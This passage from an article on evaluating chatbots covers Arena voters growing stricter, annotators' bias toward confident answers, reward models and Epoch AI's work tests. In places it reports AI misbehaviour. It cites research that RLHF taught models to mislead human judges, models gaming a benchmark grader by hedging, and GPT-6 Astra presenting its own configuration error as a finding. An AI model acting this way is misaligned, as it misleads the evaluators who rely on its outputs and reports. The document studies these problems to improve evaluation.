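The rise could have causes other than stricter voters. People may have started asking harder questions, for example, or developers may have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways. The trend was positive every time and statistically significant in all but one. The table shows some of these results, along with separate tests that follow individual voters:

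| Votes included or factors held constant | Rise in both-bad share, points a month |
|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Prompt language, type and difficulty held constant | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 |
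| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Individual voters' verdicts became harsher, which would not have happened if the site had merely attracted a more critical crowd. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better chatbots. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so the change seems to build gradually.

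The evidence on prompts is weaker. The log doesn't contain the text of prompts or answers, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical questions. In the nearest substitute, a set of frequently repeated prompts, the trend was 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96 it could be chance. The difficulty labels came from a language model and may miss ways that questions became more demanding. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That figure depends on the total share of the variation in votes that prompts are assumed to explain, and it falls to 2.7 if that share is larger.

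The models may also have changed while in use, because a developer can change a model's hidden instructions without changing its version. Only 8 of the 40 models checked passed the test for stable answer length. The trend was smaller but still clear for those 8 models.

The log identifies voters by network address, so one identifier may cover a whole office, and one person may have several. The test of the same voter on the same pair used only 11,642 votes. Even if voters did become harder to please, their votes can't show whether they demanded more of an answer or noticed more of its flaws. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost steadily over time, so the data also can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of anything else that increased over the same months.

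Stricter voters are the most likely explanation for most of the rise, since it appeared among the same voters, on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. The data end in August 2024 and models have improved greatly since then, so it is unknown whether the rise continued.

### Correcting for the drift

A platform can correct for changing standards without knowing their cause, as long as they affect all models alike. Chen and colleagues used unchanged models as a reference:

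corrected share = observed share − rise in the reference pairs' share since the starting month.

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's contests in January and 25% in August, while the share for reference pairs rises by 9 points. Subtracting that rise gives a corrected August figure of 16%, so the model has become only slightly less acceptable by January's standard.

The correction was tested on 18 unchanged models with many votes, using only pairs that did not include the model in question. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average was 0.19 points a month, with three models still rising significantly and one falling.

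This is good evidence that the drift was mostly shared across models, but not that voters caused it, because the correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they affected all models alike. The correction subtracts the same number of points from every model, but the both-bad share rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of open-weight models and by 1.55 for pairs of dated commercial versions, so it will be too large for some models and too small for others.

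Reference models still have to answer new prompts every month. Chen and colleagues suggest showing voters the same saved prompts and answers at different times as a stricter check. They also recommend reporting the uncorrected figures, because if people now need more from a chatbot, an answer that would have satisfied them in 2023 is no longer good enough.

The same problem arises when developers train on absolute verdicts collected over several years. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has since July 2026 also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. A reward model trained on both-bad votes from different dates would mix several standards unless its developers corrected for the date. To separate the two kinds of evidence, Chen and colleagues propose asking voters each time which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

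## Preferences checked against external standards

Asking voters whether each answer is acceptable still relies on their judgment. Some prompts allow an external test instead, such as running a program, looking up a fact or asking whether an employer would accept the work from its own staff. These tests can catch errors that more votes would not remove.

### Shared bias and random error

Suppose one answer to a medical question is correct but cautious, another is wrong but assured, and 70% of annotators prefer the assured one. With more votes, the wrong answer's victory becomes more certain:

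| Votes | Margin of error | Chance that the majority picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 70% |
| 11 | 27 points | 92% |
| 101 | 9 points | over 99.99% |

A confidence interval like those on Arena's leaderboard would narrow in the same way if the majority were right.

Random errors tend to cancel because they favor each answer about equally often. A bias that annotators share does not cancel. To include one in the Bradley-Terry formula, let t be the advantage that A gets from its tone:

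P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + t))).

If A is correct and better by 1 unit, but B's assured tone is worth 1.85 units, then t is −1.85 and annotators choose A 30% of the time. They would also choose A 30% of the time if tone had no effect and A were worse by 0.85 units, so votes on this pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

A researcher could measure the effect of tone by having annotators compare an assured and a cautious version of the same answer. If 86% chose the assured version, that alone would not make their preference a mistake, since people may reasonably want clear instructions when the instructions are right. The researcher would have to know which answers are correct before calling the preference a bias.

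Ratings can also be biased toward answers that sound confident, and averaging more ratings doesn't remove that bias. If everyone overrates confident answers by half a point, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical error of an average rating is 0.71 points with four ratings, 0.51 with 100 and 0.50 with 10,000. Comparing two responses cancels a rater's tendency to rate everything too high, but it cancels a bias toward confident answers only if both responses sound equally confident.

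Collecting more votes per pair can be worthwhile, but it can't correct errors that most annotators share. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs with known answers, and 80% choose correctly on 900 of them and only 20% do on the other 100. A single vote per pair is right 74% of the time, and the majority vote of a large panel is right 90%. Further votes can't raise that figure, and they can't be used to identify the 100 mistakes, because every pair has the same 80% majority.

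### Assured answers and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects people's judgments of accuracy. They instructed several language models to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and hid the instruction from annotators. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third rated its assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

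Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They acknowledge that their own labels are imperfect, but these results are better evidence of bias than a simple preference for assertive answers would be.

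The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This could mean that the ratings share the bias, but good answers may also sound more assertive because they are good.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Part of the difference may come from inconsistent marking of errors, which makes an error's effect look smaller than it is. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

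Asking about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. The researchers showed annotators some answers written for a different prompt. Annotators marked more factual errors in these answers, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts.

People can prefer a source that is often wrong without preferring its wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer, because the preferred answers could all be among the 48% without errors. Testing whether people prefer wrong answers requires checking correctness and preference on the same pairs of answers.

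### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts with known answers before and after RLHF, which trains a model on human judgments. People approved wrong answers more often afterward. This effect came from standard training, whereas earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive.

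An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and training makes it produce only the kinds of answers that people approved, in the same proportions:

| Type of answer | Chance of approval | Answers before | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 500 | 450 |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Convincingly wrong | 90% | 200 | 180 |

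Training on approval raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 68%. But people would approve 79% of the wrong answers after training, up from 42% before. Mistaken approval can therefore rise even as the model becomes more accurate, and this rise makes approval a worse way to find the model's errors.

### Votes and reward models compared with facts

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) compares real votes with a measure of factual content in 5,103 contests from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. For each query, GPT-4.1 listed about 12 facts that belong in a good answer, then scored both answers by how many of those facts they contained.

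When voters picked a winner, that answer had the clearly higher fact score 53.6% of the time. In the other cases, the scores were nearly equal or the losing answer scored higher. The losing answer scored higher for 19% of ambiguous queries, 15% of those that required a lot of knowledge and 14% of those that required a lot of reasoning. One ambiguous query was "Potatoes". The voter preferred an answer about cooking and varieties, but one about history and nutrition had the higher fact score. Neither verdict is a mistake, because the person didn't specify what they wanted.

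The fact scores are also not a fully independent standard. GPT-4.1 took its facts from web pages and from the two competing answers, so a false claim in an answer could be counted as a fact. Taking facts from the answers alone changed the agreement with voters by only 0.1 percentage points. The scores also don't penalize false statements, so they measure completeness better than accuracy. A voter who rejected a longer answer because it contained an error would count as disagreeing with the fact scores.

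Some benchmarks test reward models separately on predicting human preference and on recognizing correct answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, list both scores for a range of models, including these three older ones:

| Reward model | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.8 | 60.3 |

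Starling leads Eurus by 3.2 points on preference but only 0.3 on correctness. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate why a developer would want both scores.

The reward model that Wang and He's team built generates many possible scores for each response. They report that its decisions improve when it abstains on cases where those scores vary widely. Its scores also form more separate clusters when human annotators disagree. Abstaining can prevent mistakes when the scores show uncertainty, but it offers little protection against a bias that all the annotators share, because a model trained on their judgments can learn to give consistently high scores to wrong answers that sound confident. Training several reward models on the same judgments has the same weakness, since they may all learn the bias and produce similar scores.

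### Style against substance

One remedy is to estimate how much a feature such as length affects votes and subtract that effect, as LMArena's style adjustments are meant to do. This works well when the feature varies independently of quality. But suppose longer programming answers win partly because they look thorough and partly because they include a necessary step that shorter answers omit. If length is the only feature measured, its estimated effect will include both advantages, and the correction will penalize models for including the step. Checking whether the code runs would help separate the two effects.

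Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers had similar quality ratings. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways.

Style can still affect scores when a grading scheme replaces votes. Mercor (2026), a company that tests AI models on professional work, found in July that models were raising their scores on its APEX-Agents benchmark by hedging heavily. The revised version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place, with 68.6%, but other models changed places. The original scheme's error was the opposite of the crowdworkers', who had trusted assured answers too much. A scheme that rewards any mention of the right answer could give hedging too much credit, because a model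 can list several possibilities without choosing one.

### Ranking models and meeting a standard

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and made one attempt at each task without human help.

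In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the output length of the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone comparing two finished reports for clarity could easily miss such an error.

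*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports newer models' results on the test in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but Fable averaged 82% on the hand-graded test and Astra averaged 65%. Yet none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

Comparing the two leaders' work could have shown that Fable's was better, perhaps on every task, but not that Epoch couldn't use either model's work without changes. The average score doesn't fully show this either. A model that met every requirement on six out of ten tasks and none on the other four would average only 60%, but Epoch could use its work on those six tasks unchanged. A model that met 82% of the requirements on each task would rank higher, but Epoch would have to change its work on all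 of them.

AI models could do some tasks of this kind. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. In November, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch expects of a contractor, but not as well as it expects of an employee, so whether a response is good enough depends on which standard applies.

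Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If one of these models had been the annotator, it could have ranked the worse work first, and it would probably have made the same error if asked again.

The 17-point difference between Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra is less certain than the finding that neither met the standard. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 20 points across 11 tasks, the number used in October, the standard error of the average difference would be about 6 points. The result also applies only to Epoch's kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, although it described the model as weak at software engineering.

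The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, because models can be good at different things. Earlier versions of the same models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had similar totals on Epoch's index (166 and 164). But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable led 167 to 164 in software.

### Where quality is a matter of taste

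Some standards for work are personal judgments. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counted a test task as complete only if the researcher would want to use the result. This is an absolute standard, but another researcher might have accepted work that this one rejected.

The graphics task in Epoch's October test depended partly on taste and partly on things that can be checked. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The numbers in a chart can be checked for accuracy, and how well it communicates can be partly tested, for instance by timing how long readers take to find its main result. If readers understood both charts equally well, the choice between them would depend only on Epoch's house style, and an organization that liked dense charts could reasonably choose the crowded one.

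Expert judgment helps most when experts know something that ordinary annotators don't. A doctor, for example, can recognize a dangerous dose in a well-written answer. A poet may notice more in a poem than most readers do, but the poet's ranking doesn't prove that readers who prefer another poem are wrong. There is no answer key for comparing two poems about a goldfish, as there was for the colors of the rainbow in RewardBench 2.

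It is also less clear what counts as a shared bias in such cases. If 70% of readers prefer the more assured of two poems, its tone may be part of what makes it better for them. A developer can still check whether the annotators resemble the poems' intended readers and make the same choice after more thought. These checks can show that a verdict is unrepresentative or unstable, but they can't show that it is false, because they also rely on preferences.
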